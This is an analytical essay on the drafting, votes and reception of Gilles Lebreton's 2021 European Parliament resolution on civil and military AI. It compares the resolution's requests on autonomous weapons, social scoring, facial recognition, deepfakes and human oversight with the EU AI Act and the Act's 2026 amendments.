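# The reception and influence of Gilles Lebreton's 2021 European Parliament report on civil and military AI

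## What the report said and what legal force it had

The Lebreton report is a European Parliament text on the civil and military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Parliament adopted it as a resolution on 20 January 2021, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. Parliament asked for common EU rules on AI that would also cover the armed forces, and for human control over AI in war and public administration. It also asked for a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result.

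The resolution was not legally binding, so its effect has to be judged by what other institutions did next. The most obvious place to look is the AI Act, the EU regulation that the European Commission (the EU's executive) proposed in April 2021, three months after the vote, and that Parliament and the member states adopted in 2024. The timing suggests a link, but the Act excludes military use (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025), which takes up half of the Lebreton report.

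The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2020) notes that Parliament had recently approved three other reports on AI, covering ethics, civil liability and intellectual property, and had set up a special committee on the subject. A rule in the AI Act that resembles a request in the Lebreton report may therefore come from one of those texts, or from the Commission's own work. Agreement with the report is even weaker evidence of its influence, since an MEP who voted for it may have held the same view for years. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), passed by 566 votes to 47, had already called for a common EU position on such weapons.

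Gilles Lebreton, who drafted the report, is a French jurist and a member of Marine Le Pen's party, the National Rally. He taught public law at the University of Le Havre and entered the European Parliament in 2014. In 2021 he sat with Identity and Democracy, the far-right group to which the National Rally then belonged.

### How Parliament made the text

MEPs normally legislate on a bill written by the Commission, but an own-initiative report is written without one. A committee chooses a subject, gets permission from the leaders of the political groups and proposes a position for Parliament. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the text and steers it through committee. The other groups name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and negotiate the wording on their behalf.

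The Legal Affairs Committee made Lebreton rapporteur on 27 January 2020, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, the official record of the procedure. On 29 April he produced a working document, an outline for discussion that gave considerable space to military uses. When the committee debated the subject on 16 June, several members wanted the report to cover state authority outside the military field too, and Lebreton chose health and justice. Some also asked for private international law, the rules that settle which country's courts hear a cross-border dispute and which country's law applies. He added a part on that as well, but kept it short, citing Parliament's limits on length. Lebreton gives this account of the drafting in the explanatory statement at the end of the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the official French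 version of the report.

Lebreton's draft is dated 14 July 2020. Four other committees sent opinions, which are suggestions that the lead committee may accept or reject. The opinions from Internal Market, Foreign Affairs and Transport date from July, but the Civil Liberties opinion dates from November. MEPs tabled amendments to the draft in September. Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's documents, lists 387 amendments on the file.

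The text grew longer as a result. One of the September amendments, which Parltrack reproduces, urged the EU to act as a global "norm-setter" for AI. Its sponsors proposed inserting it after paragraph 26 of the draft, and much of its wording ended up in paragraph 91 of the final version.

Whole passages also match the opinions almost word for word. Paragraph 2, on the values behind EU defence policy, is the first suggestion of the Foreign Affairs Committee. The passages on facial recognition (56), social scoring (72) and deepfakes (76) match suggestions from the Civil Liberties Committee, whose rapporteur was Patryk Jaki of the European Conservatives and Reformists. *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Parliament press release announcing the vote, led with social scoring and deepfakes. Even if those two requests shaped later law, that would not show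 that Lebreton himself influenced it.

The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 10 December 2020 by 16 votes to 4 and tabled it for the full Parliament on 4 January 2021. In plenary, MEPs can demand a separate vote on a paragraph, or a split vote, which lets them reject some of its words and keep the rest. Parltrack lists such votes on seven paragraphs (22, 28, 33, 34, 37, 50 and 56) and a vote on a single amendment. MEPs kept every contested passage and rejected the amendment, so Parliament adopted the committee's text unchanged, with the same paragraph numbers.

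### What the resolution could and could not do

A resolution of this kind states Parliament's position and asks others to act on it. It cannot bind a member state, amend a law or oblige the Commission to propose one. The only step it requires, in its last paragraph, is for Parliament's President to forward the text to the Commission and the Council, where national governments sit.

The Council of the European Union gave the Lebreton resolution no special treatment. Two days after the vote, its secretariat circulated *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (2021), which lists the resolution fifth among 24 non-legislative acts. The secretariat invited the governments to "take note of" them all.

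The Commission usually replies to resolutions in writing, as it did to this one on 9 July 2021, but a reply need not contain much. In its *Non-substantial follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on the White Paper* (2025), the Commission declined to respond formally to Parliament's requests on European defence, on the grounds that a policy paper it had adopted a week after that resolution already covered them.

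A resolution cannot oblige officials to take account of it, but it can give them wording to borrow or show them where a majority lies. Lawyers call such texts soft law, which on the conventional view offers guidance without binding anyone, though Burri adds in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that there is room for nuance in that view.

Parliament has a stronger instrument, which it did not use for the Lebreton report. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a majority of all MEPs, including those absent, may ask the Commission to propose legislation. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons. Parliament's files for such requests carry the code INL. The 2020 file on the ethics of AI was one of them, as the reference number in Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows.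 The Lebreton file carries the code INI, for an ordinary own-initiative report.

The preamble makes the report's legal status slightly less clear by citing Article 225 and wrongly attributing it to the Treaty on European Union, which has no article with that number. Citing the article does not turn an own-initiative report into a request for legislation. The resolution did have enough votes for such a request, since it got 364 and a majority of Parliament's 705 seats was 353.

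### What MEPs asked for

The report starts from a gap in the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a policy paper on how the Commission might regulate AI. In recital K of the resolution (recitals are the lettered statements before the numbered paragraphs), MEPs observe that the White Paper took no account of military uses. In recital N they call it indispensable to raise the subject of AI in defence at European level.

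Paragraph 1 contains the remedy they wanted: a common European legal framework, with harmonised definitions and shared ethical principles, that includes the military use of AI. They proposed two definitions to the Commission:

- An "AI system" is a system, either based on software or embedded in hardware, that displays behaviour simulating intelligence. It does so by, among other things, collecting and processing data, interpreting its environment and acting with some degree of autonomy towards specific goals.
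- An AI system is "autonomous" if it works by interpreting certain inputs and using a set of predetermined instructions without being limited to them. Its goal and its developer's design choices still constrain it.

Paragraphs 3 to 50 concern international law and the armed forces. Paragraph 3 sets the standard that most of the others rely on, which is that AI needs meaningful human control in both military and civil use. A person should always have "the means to correct, halt or disable it", in the words of the European Parliament's English summary, in case of unforeseen behaviour, accidents, cyber-attacks, or outsiders interfering with the technology or acquiring it.

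Parliament used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 had put at the centre of the debate on autonomous weapons from 2013 onwards. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* (2013) describes the term as a "placeholder", meaning that some human control is necessary but people still have to work out how much and what kind. MEPs answered part of that question in paragraph 26, which requires that a human operator fully understand the situation, that the system be predictable and reliable, and that the operator be able to notice changed circumstances and break off an attack. They did not specify how long the operator should have to decide or what information should be on the screen.

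The report ties responsibility to human control. Paragraph 8 states that autonomous decision-making does not relieve humans of responsibility, and that it must always be possible to identify the person responsible for a decision. Under paragraph 9, states, parties to a conflict and individuals also remain responsible for accidental and undesired effects. Paragraph 22 addresses cases where a human formally makes the decision but relies entirely on the machine's recommendation. MEPs ask for transparency and for an independent authority to regularly audit high-risk systems held by public or military bodies.

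Paragraph 27 defines lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as weapons without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. The paragraphs on these weapons both call for a ban and set conditions for lawful use, and they drew most of the separate votes in plenary. MEPs backed the existing forum for international talks, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States have discussed autonomous weapons under this 1980 UN treaty, mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts.

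MEPs welcomed military AI for training (paragraph 10), monitoring soldiers' health (13) and robots that clear mines or fight fires (16). They wanted European systems to stay compatible with those of allies (47), and called for more investment in European defence AI and an end to technological dependence in its supply chains (55).

Paragraphs 51 to 76 leave the battlefield for the authority of the state. The first of them probably comes closest to the politics of Lebreton's own party. Member states should reduce their dependence on foreign data, and should make sure that powerful private groups, above all those in foreign ownership, do not use their command of advanced AI to challenge public authority or take its place. Most of the others protect the individual who deals with an official, a doctor or a judge:

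- People should learn when a public authority has based a decision about them on an AI system's output, and should be able to contest it before a human (58).
- Doctors must always be free to depart from the solution an AI system offers, and remain responsible for doing so (65).
- AI may speed up court proceedings (67), but it may not replace a human in giving judgment (69), and judges keep final responsibility (73).

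The resolution's full title excludes criminal justice. Wahl (2021) noted in *EP Input on AI* that the resolution does not focus on it, though paragraph 70 recalls some general principles for AI in that field.

The requests differ in strength. In paragraph 56, MEPs asked the Commission to assess what a moratorium on facial recognition would mean and, depending on the result, to consider one in public spaces, schools and hospitals, and for police use in places such as airports. They went much further in paragraph 72, demanding an explicit ban on public authorities' large-scale use of social scoring to restrict citizens' rights. That wording does not cover private companies. In paragraph 76, they called for creators of deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) to have to disclose that the material is not original, with strict limits on deepfakes made for electoral purposes.

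Paragraphs 77 to 87 cover transport, from railway signalling to military logistics. Paragraphs 88 to 91 cover private international law and global standards, and include a request for special EU rules on cross-border damage from self-driving vehicles. The closing principles, in paragraphs 92 to 95, discuss the courts again and repeat the general claim that the law must govern AI.

### The idea behind it

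Lebreton wrote in the explanatory statement that AI can endanger democratic principles and the rule of law, and that people must face those dangers with open eyes. He saw this as the theme that united the report. He closed by quoting the philosopher Martin Heidegger's claim that people are most at the mercy of technology when they regard it as neutral. Parliament does not vote on explanatory statements, so this part represents only his views.

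After the plenary vote, Lebreton said in the European Parliament's press release that AI "must always remain a tool used only to assist decision-making" or help people act, and must never relieve humans of their responsibility. He also described the report as a way to prepare the Commission's legislative proposal. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes his own statement from the next day, in which he said the report's purpose was to make recommendations for "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health".

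The emphasis on sovereignty is Lebreton's. In the text that Parliament adopted, MEPs repeatedly look to the Union for a common framework, a single voice in arms talks and worldwide standards. They even call the European framework the only relevant one for cooperation on military AI (47), which is odd in a report by a National Rally politician.

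## How MEPs, campaigners and legal commentators responded

The sharpest dispute was over how MEPs could both call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and set conditions for using them. Paragraph 27 defines LAWS as lacking meaningful human control, and in paragraph 29 MEPs call for an EU-wide strategy against them and a ban on "killer robots". Yet under paragraph 34, LAWS are lawful as a last resort if they are under strict human control and a person can take over command at any time. Under paragraph 37, they may be used only in clearly defined cases, and the state must write down detailed authorisation procedures in advance and make them available to the public, or at least to its national parliament.

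### Two meanings of "LAWS"

Read literally, the definition means that paragraph 34 permits no LAWS, because a weapon under strict human control has meaningful human control and so is not a LAWS. This reading removes the contradiction, but it makes paragraph 37 very odd, since no state needs authorisation procedures for weapons it may never use.

The passages fit together better if "LAWS" has a broad sense, covering any weapon that can pick and attack a target by itself, supervised or not, and a narrow sense, covering only those that nobody meaningfully controls. MEPs could then ban the narrow class and set conditions for the rest. Paragraph 41 of the European Parliament report supports this reading because it rules out European Defence Fund money for LAWS "without meaningful human control", a phrase that would be redundant if every LAWS lacked such control.

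The drafting history shows how both meanings entered the text. Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Marcos ROS SEMPERE related to 2020/2013(INI)* reproduces the changes proposed by a Spanish MEP who was shadow rapporteur for the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the main centre-left group, and the draft wording he wanted to change. Lebreton had described LAWS in the broad sense, as weapons that can identify a target and decide to attack it without human intervention. Consistent with that description, he called them lawful only if a human could take over at any time, and wanted a ban on systems with no human control.

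Ros Sempere proposed replacing Lebreton's definition with the narrow one Parliament had used in 2018 and adding the ban on "killer robots". The final text includes both changes, but MEPs also kept the conditions for lawful use, which Lebreton had written with his own definition in mind.

MEPs adopted two standards of human control and did not settle which one prevails. Suppose a drone chooses its own targets and fires unless a supervisor stops it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The drone meets the condition in paragraph 34, because the supervisor can take over, and arguably meets the general standard in paragraph 3. But it fails paragraph 27, which requires human operators always to make the decision to select a target and take lethal action.

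### How MEPs voted

The report was more controversial than the committee vote of 16 to 4 suggests. All seven voting members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) supported it, as did three from Identity and Democracy (ID), two from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and one unattached member. The liberal Renew group split two to two. Among the Greens, Heidi Hautala voted in favour and Sergey Lagodinsky against. Emmanuel Maurel of the Left also voted against. Lagodinsky and Maurel were their groups' shadow rapporteurs.

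Five S&D members, including Ros Sempere, are on the committee's attendance list but not in its roll call, which shows no abstentions. They apparently did not vote, and the committee's record gives no reason. If all five had voted against, the result would have been 16 to 9.

The plenary votes are more informative because MEPs voted separately on the disputed passages. The figures come from the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021).

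| Passage (paragraph) | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight and transparency (22, first part) | 668 | 2 | 23 |
| Independent audits of high-risk systems (22, second part) | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| Talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW (28, first part) | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| EU role in harmonising military AI policy (28, second part) | 571 | 71 | 51 |
| Arms race moving faster than common rules (33) | 396 | 274 | 23 |
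| Ban on systems wholly outside human control (34, first part) | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| LAWS lawful as a last resort, under strict control (34, second part) | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| LAWS only in clearly defined cases (37) | 362 | 301 | 30 |
| Enforcing non-proliferation of LAWS (50) | 417 | 215 | 61 |
| Considering a facial-recognition moratorium (56, first part) | 556 | 103 | 34 |
| Assessing the moratorium's consequences first (56, second part) | 345 | 323 | 25 |
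| Amendment to the paragraph on social scoring (72), rejected | 223 | 454 | 16 |
| Whole resolution | 364 | 274 | 52 |

Almost everyone agreed on banning weapons wholly outside human control. The "last resort" wording, also in paragraph 34, passed by only 46 votes, so 23 members changing sides would have tied the vote. If that wording had been rejected, the paragraph would have kept the ban but no longer permitted use as a last resort.

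Paragraphs 33, 37 and 50, which also met substantial opposition, all assume that some states will have LAWS and that others must manage them. Opponents may have disliked that premise, though this cannot be confirmed from the voting figures. The official results attribute the requests for separate votes to "MEPs" and do not name a political group.

The vote on the prior assessment of a facial-recognition moratorium was even closer, and would have been tied if 11 members had changed sides. Without the assessment, MEPs would have asked the Commission to consider a moratorium immediately, but would not have demanded one.

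The failed amendment to paragraph 72 is harder to interpret. That paragraph covers both mass surveillance and social scoring, and the official results do not include the amendment's wording or its sponsors' names. MEPs may have rejected a stricter ban on social scoring, a weaker one or something else.

The same results do not break down the final vote by group, but the groups' sizes allow rough inferences. The S&D had about 145 seats, so well over a hundred of the 274 votes against must have come from other groups. The EPP, ECR and ID together had about 325 seats. Even if all their members voted in favour, the report would have needed about 40 more votes to reach 364, and Renew is the most likely source of most of them.

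Parliament had been far more united in September 2018, when it adopted its resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 92% of votes were in favour, compared with 57% for the Lebreton report. Six groups, from the EPP to the Left, tabled the 2018 text together, according to the European Parliament summary. Marine Le Pen's party's group at the time was not among them.

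The 664 votes for banning uncontrolled systems suggest that the old consensus on killer robots was still there. The fall in overall support since 2018 does not mean that a third of MEPs had changed their minds about them, because the 2018 resolution dealt only with that subject, while the Lebreton report also covered facial recognition, courts, health care and transport. Parliament's membership had also changed after an election and the departure of the British members.

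### The Socialist objection and the reply to it

The S&D is the only political group known to have published its reasons for voting against the report. On the day of the vote, it said the text failed to respect Parliament's 2018 position, crossed "a clear red line" on human control in military use, and was too weak on facial recognition in public areas. Ros Sempere accused ID, with conservative support, of trying to "muddy the waters" of Parliament's stance on killer robots. Tiemo Wölken, the group's spokesperson on legal affairs, said the report should have made clear to the Commission that public authorities' use of facial recognition needed a moratorium.

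The objection about weapons is weak if it means that MEPs abandoned the 2018 ban. They repeated their earlier position in paragraphs 27, 32 and 49, and again asked for a legally binding international instrument. In paragraph 34 they demanded a ban, without exception, on systems wholly outside human control. The 2018 ban never covered weapons under meaningful human control, so paragraph 34 permits something new only if the ability to take over command falls short of such control. Whether it does is a serious question, since a supervisor may have only seconds to notice a mistake, but the S&D statement did not discuss it.

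Ros Sempere's amendments also weaken his complaint. He kept the conditional permission for LAWS, which in his version "can be authorized only if" they are under strict human control. His condition was tougher than Lebreton's because it required a human to be in control at all times, instead of merely able to take over. He also proposed deleting the paragraph that became 37, which stayed in, and one noting that the European Defence Fund finances military research "even when they concern LAWS", which does not appear in the final text.

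The Socialists had a better point about clarity, because a government that opposed a treaty could quote paragraph 34 alone as evidence that Parliament considered LAWS lawful under certain conditions. The 2018 resolution contained no such sentence.

The group did want more on facial recognition than Parliament adopted. But the cautious wording came from the Civil Liberties Committee, not from Lebreton, and the committee had approved its opinion by 56 votes to 4. All 14 S&D members who took part voted in favour, as did all seven Greens, though they may have disliked that passage while supporting the opinion as a whole. Ros Sempere himself had asked in September for strict criteria, democratic scrutiny and, where necessary, judicial review of facial recognition. His amendment did not mention a moratorium.

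Party politics probably also contributed to S&D's refusal to vote for the final report. The group's short statement mentions the far right three times, and its members seem to have agreed with much of what Lebreton proposed. Wölken's principle that AI "can only assist human decisions, but never lead them" is very close to what Lebreton said after the vote. S&D members must also have voted in large numbers for parts of the report, since some passages met almost no opposition.

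### Objections from the other groups

Some members of the Left wanted to go much further than the S&D. Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)* records what Wallace, an Irish member of the group, proposed in the Foreign Affairs Committee. He wanted a total ban on autonomous weapons "regardless of the degree of automation" and an end to research into gradually automating weapons. He also wanted to delete the committee's list of minimum requirements for military AI, presumably because such a list implies that some military AI is acceptable.

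MEPs defended a similar position in a Civil Liberties Committee amendment, which Parltrack also reproduces. They argued that meaningful human oversight is hard to define and harder to monitor, especially in war. Because negotiators would spend years on definitions while armies deployed the weapons, they said, the precautionary principle required an immediate ban on all autonomous weapons, including partly autonomous ones. This objection applies to the 2018 resolution as much as to the Lebreton report, because both depend on meaningful human control. It has some force, given that MEPs used two versions of that idea in a single text. The proposal's weakness is its breadth, because it could also ban defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

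Other MEPs worried about too much regulation. One amendment in the Legal Affairs Committee would have added that European rules on military AI should not reduce the power or effectiveness of the armies of member states or other NATO countries. MEPs left this out of the final text.

The EPP, Renew, the Greens and the Left are not known to have issued statements on the plenary vote comparable to the S&D's. The Greens had led the campaign for the 2018 resolution. Their security spokesperson, Bodil Valero, said then that people should never give up the power to decide over life and death, according to EU Reporter's *European Parliament to call for a ban on #KillerRobots* (2018). Her view explains why a Green might have opposed paragraph 34, but she was speaking two years before Lebreton wrote his report, and the two Greens who voted in committee disagreed about the report.

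### Campaigners

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, had welcomed Parliament's earlier texts. In 2014 MEPs voted by 534 to 49 for a resolution on armed drones that included a call to ban fully autonomous weapons. In *European Parliament resolution a first*, the campaign said the call would probably influence policy in EU countries, although it was not binding. In *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018), it urged governments to act on Parliament's new resolution and begin negotiating a treaty.

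Neither article is a response to the Lebreton report. There is no known public reaction to it from the coalition, its members PAX and Human Rights Watch, or digital-rights groups.

Campaigners may have said nothing publicly because they disliked the conditional wording or saw little news in a third call for a ban. Some may have lobbied MEPs privately. They also had reason to concentrate on governments, which would have to negotiate any treaty and disagreed about whether to have one. In its 2018 article, the campaign noted that Austria wanted talks on a binding instrument, while France regarded a non-binding political declaration as the final goal. The lack of a known reaction is therefore poor evidence of approval or hostility, and suggests at most that the report was not a major event for these organisations.

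### Press and legal commentary

Journalists mostly repeated what Parliament's press office had told them. Tigner's *No ‘human-out-of-the-loop' for autonomous weapons, says new European Parliament report*, written for the defence publisher Janes, covered the committee vote and quoted the "last resort" sentence from the committee's statement. It also quoted Lebreton on human control, but in words that match a passage of the July draft that the committee had rewritten.

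After the plenary vote, Tigner's *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI* reported that Parliament wanted to prohibit LAWS, but left out the conditions for using them. It called the report's adoption "overwhelming", although the vote was 364 to 274. Tigner's first article had said that LAWS could be lawful. Both that claim and the reported ban have a basis in the text, but he did not point out the tension between them.

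Other outlets emphasised different parts of the same material. Digital Watch's *European Parliament committee adopts guidelines for military and non-military use of AI* gave the conditions for lawful use. The Defense Post's *EU Adopts Ethical Guidelines for Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* mentioned both the last-resort condition and a prohibition. Silicon Republic emphasised the ban and presented sentences from Parliament's press release as quotations from the report. The Brussels defence site Bruxelles2 came closest to describing the actual dispute. Its headline, *Artificial intelligence: the red line on killer robots crossed?*, echoed the Socialists' phrase, and its introduction described the position as firm but too weak for some.

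Legal commentators were no more critical, and one commentary was careless. *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, published on the specialist site ai-regulation.com, dates the vote to 20 January 2020 and attributes it to the Legal Affairs Committee. The Council of the European Union's list of adopted acts confirms that both details are wrong. The article also treats the committee's December text as a separate, earlier resolution. On weapons, it repeats the call for a ban but omits the conditions in paragraphs 34 and 37. On facial recognition, it says that Parliament invited the Commission to consider a moratorium but leaves out the prior assessment, thus describing the version that 323 MEPs had supported in a losing vote.

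Wahl's summary in eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, is more reliable. He correctly reported that the Commission was to assess a moratorium's consequences, and placed the resolution in the debate leading up to the Commission's expected proposal on AI. He concentrated on justice and fundamental rights, and did not examine the paragraphs on lethal autonomous weapon systems or judge whether Parliament's requests were wise or workable.

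## How the report compares with the AI Act

Lebreton wanted his report to prepare the Commission's proposal and was confident that it would shape future EU rules on AI, according to *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission published the proposal on 21 April 2021. The table compares the report's main requests with that proposal, the Act that Parliament and the governments adopted in 2024, and the Act as they amended it in 2026. Numbers in brackets in the second column refer to paragraphs of the report.

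| Subject | Lebreton report | Proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Inside a common framework (1) | Outside, if exclusively military (Art. 2(3)) | Outside, with defence and national security (Art. 2(3)) | Same wording |
| Social scoring | Ban on mass scoring by public authorities to restrict rights (72) | Conditional ban for public authorities and anyone acting for them (Art. 5(1)(c)) | Conditional ban for public and private bodies (Art. 5(1)(c)) | In application since February 2025 |
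| Human oversight | All military and civil AI (3); decisions by public authorities (52) | High-risk systems (Art. 14) | High-risk systems (Art. 14) | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Facial recognition | Assess a moratorium, then consider one (56) | Ban on live police use in public, with exceptions (Art. 5(1)(d)) | Similar ban, tighter conditions (Art. 5(1)(h)) | In application since February 2025 |
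| Deepfakes | Creators disclose; strict limits in elections (76) | Users disclose (Art. 52(3)) | Users disclose and providers mark output (Art. 50) | In application since August 2026, with a short delay for marking by older systems |
| Definition of AI | Systems that simulate intelligence (1) | Software built with listed techniques (Art. 3(1)) | Machine-based systems that infer outputs from inputs (Art. 3(1)) | Same wording |

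### Military use

The Commission left the armed forces out of the proposal, as it had in the White Paper. Under Article 2(3), which ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) quotes, the regulation would not apply to AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes".

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) explains that military AI was excluded because its use has implications for the Common Foreign and Security Policy. National governments run that policy under a separate part of the treaties, which rules out ordinary legislation. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the proposal rested mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works. That article is a poor basis for rules on how armies select targets. MEPs did not say in paragraph 1 which treaty power would support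 the framework they wanted.

The obstacle was probably smaller for the sale of military AI than for its use in combat. The EU already had single-market directives on defence procurement and on moving military goods between member states. The Commission did not discuss similar single-market rules for military AI when it explained the scope of its impact assessment.

The 2024 Act has a longer exclusion. It covers AI systems "where and in so far as" they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Recital 24, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, justifies the military part by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the member states, and the special character of national and EU defence policy. It describes public international law, to which that policy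 is subject, as the more appropriate framework.

The words "in so far as" matter for dual-use systems, meaning those with both civil and military uses. The Commission had said in 2021 that such products would be covered, but its wording left some doubt about what happened once an army had bought one. The 2024 text makes the answer depend on the purpose of each sale or use. Take software that recognises vehicles in drone footage:

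- If a company sells it to both road authorities and armies, the company must comply with the Act. An army may still use it for military purposes outside the Act.
- If the company sells it only for civil use and an army later adapts it, the army's use falls outside the Act. The recital, in the copy published by the data protection firm DATUREX, covers this case expressly.
- If an army lends a purely military version to the police, the Act applies to the police use, and the police must make sure that the system complies.

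The Act therefore does not regulate the targeting software that worried MEPs most, although humanitarian law still applies to it. Parliament did not press for paragraph 1 in the negotiations, and the amendments MEPs adopted in June 2023 left the Commission's military exclusion unchanged.

### Social scoring

The report and the Act match most closely on social scoring. Article 5(1)(c) of the proposal would have stopped public authorities, and anyone acting for them, from rating people's trustworthiness over time by their social behaviour or personality. The ban would have applied only if the score led to harmful treatment that was either disproportionate to the person's behaviour or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

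The proposed AI Act would have banned a city council from moving a family down the housing list because of what the parents post online, since the council would be using data from one part of their lives to punish them in another. A private letting agency could have done the same without breaking this rule. The European Parliament's *Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (2022) examined such differences between the rules for public and private bodies, and social scoring was one of its three subjects. During the negotiations, Parliament and the governments both dropped the restriction to public authorities, so the final ban also covers the letting agency.

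The Act still permits a good deal of scoring. The recital on the ban, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, protects lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose. For example, a bank may still judge a loan application by the applicant's income and debts.

Paragraph 72 was wider than the Act in one respect: it did not require the harm to be disproportionate or to occur in an unrelated setting. But it covered only mass scoring by public authorities, so the Act's extension to companies cannot have come from that paragraph. Paragraph 51 discusses powerful private groups, but it concerns the authority of the state rather than the scoring of individuals.

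China's Social Credit System was an obvious foreign example for both texts. Genicot notes in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that it explicitly inspired the Act's ban on social scoring. China had announced the system in 2014, so European institutions did not need Lebreton's report to learn about it.

### Human oversight

MEPs called for human control in general in paragraph 3. In paragraph 52, they also asked member states for safeguards on public authorities' use of AI, which can produce biased decisions. They wanted safeguards such as meaningful human supervision, transparency and a way to contest the result.

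Article 14 of the AI Act is narrower than the report but much more specific. It applies only to high-risk systems, which are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as policing, courts and public benefits. The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

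Consider a company that sells a city software for assessing housing benefit claims. The software reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. Because Annex III of the Act lists eligibility for essential public benefits, the system is high-risk, and Article 14 requires the company to do roughly the following:

1. It chooses oversight measures that fit the risk, the software's autonomy and the setting. If the software might wrongly refuse people with irregular earnings, the measures have to address that.
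2. It builds those measures into the product where this is technically feasible, and identifies any that the city must put in place itself.
3. It enables the caseworker to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to spot faults, such as a sudden run of refusals from one district.
4. It helps the caseworker stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The screen might, for example, show the applicant's file before the recommendation.
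5. It makes the recommendation interpretable, perhaps by listing the income figures and rules behind it.
6. It lets the caseworker ignore or reverse the recommendation, and stop the software with a button or a similar procedure.

The city then also has duties under Article 26, including assigning human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. This guidance is far more practical than paragraph 52. Yet Article 14 does not require the caseworker to study every claim, and a caseworker with 200 files a day may approve whatever the software suggests. MEPs had warned of that danger in paragraph 22.

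The report also went further than the Act in that MEPs wanted people to be able to contest a decision before a human. Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation, which may help them appeal but does not give them a right to do so. EU data protection law separately restricts solely automated decisions.

The two texts are close in principle on the use of AI in courts. The AI Act classes AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, and states in recital 61 that final decisions must remain a human activity.

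### Facial recognition and deepfakes

In paragraph 56, MEPs had narrowly voted to ask the Commission to assess a possible moratorium on facial recognition. The Commission instead proposed a ban on live identification of people by the police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing serious threats such as terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects in serious crimes. The proposal was stricter than paragraph 56 on that use, but weaker on schools and hospitals, where the possible moratorium would have covered use by public authorities generally.

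The request for disclosure of deepfakes reappears in Article 52(3) of the proposal and Article 50 of the Act. The Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Neither text contains the strict limits on election deepfakes that MEPs had sought, although the Act classifies AI meant to influence how people vote as high-risk.

### The Act in December 2026

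The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its provisions set to apply in stages from February 2025 to August 2027. The bans came first, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing that timetable, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the requirements for the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities for the postponement.

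Article 14 is the Act's nearest equivalent to the meaningful human control that MEPs asked for almost six years ago. It is among the postponed provisions, so it does not yet bind the company in the housing benefit example.

The legislators did not change the wording of Article 14, but a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit how far the article applies to some AI in regulated products, where other EU product law offers equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. This power does not cover systems that are high-risk only because Annex III lists their use, such as the benefits software. The amendments also move machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

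Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Act's existing bans and its duties for general-purpose AI models continued to apply, and that most transparency duties still started on 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks.

Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image tool can also violate the bans if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards. The bans go well beyond the labels that Lebreton's report proposed for deepfakes. The legislators said they introduced the bans because such tools had spread since 2024.

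### Where the Commission got its ideas

The Commission did not include the Lebreton resolution among the parliamentary texts it said it had taken into account. Its explanatory memorandum cites the October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright, and two further reports, one on criminal justice and one on education and culture. Their file numbers run from 2020/2012 to 2020/2017, omitting only 2020/2013, which is Lebreton's.

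The impact assessment's account of the political background also omits Lebreton's report, which Parliament had already adopted, although it includes the reports on criminal justice and education, which it describes as "forthcoming". Officials were still adding sources after the plenary vote, since the same pages cite Council of Europe guidelines on facial recognition dated 28 January 2021, eight days later.

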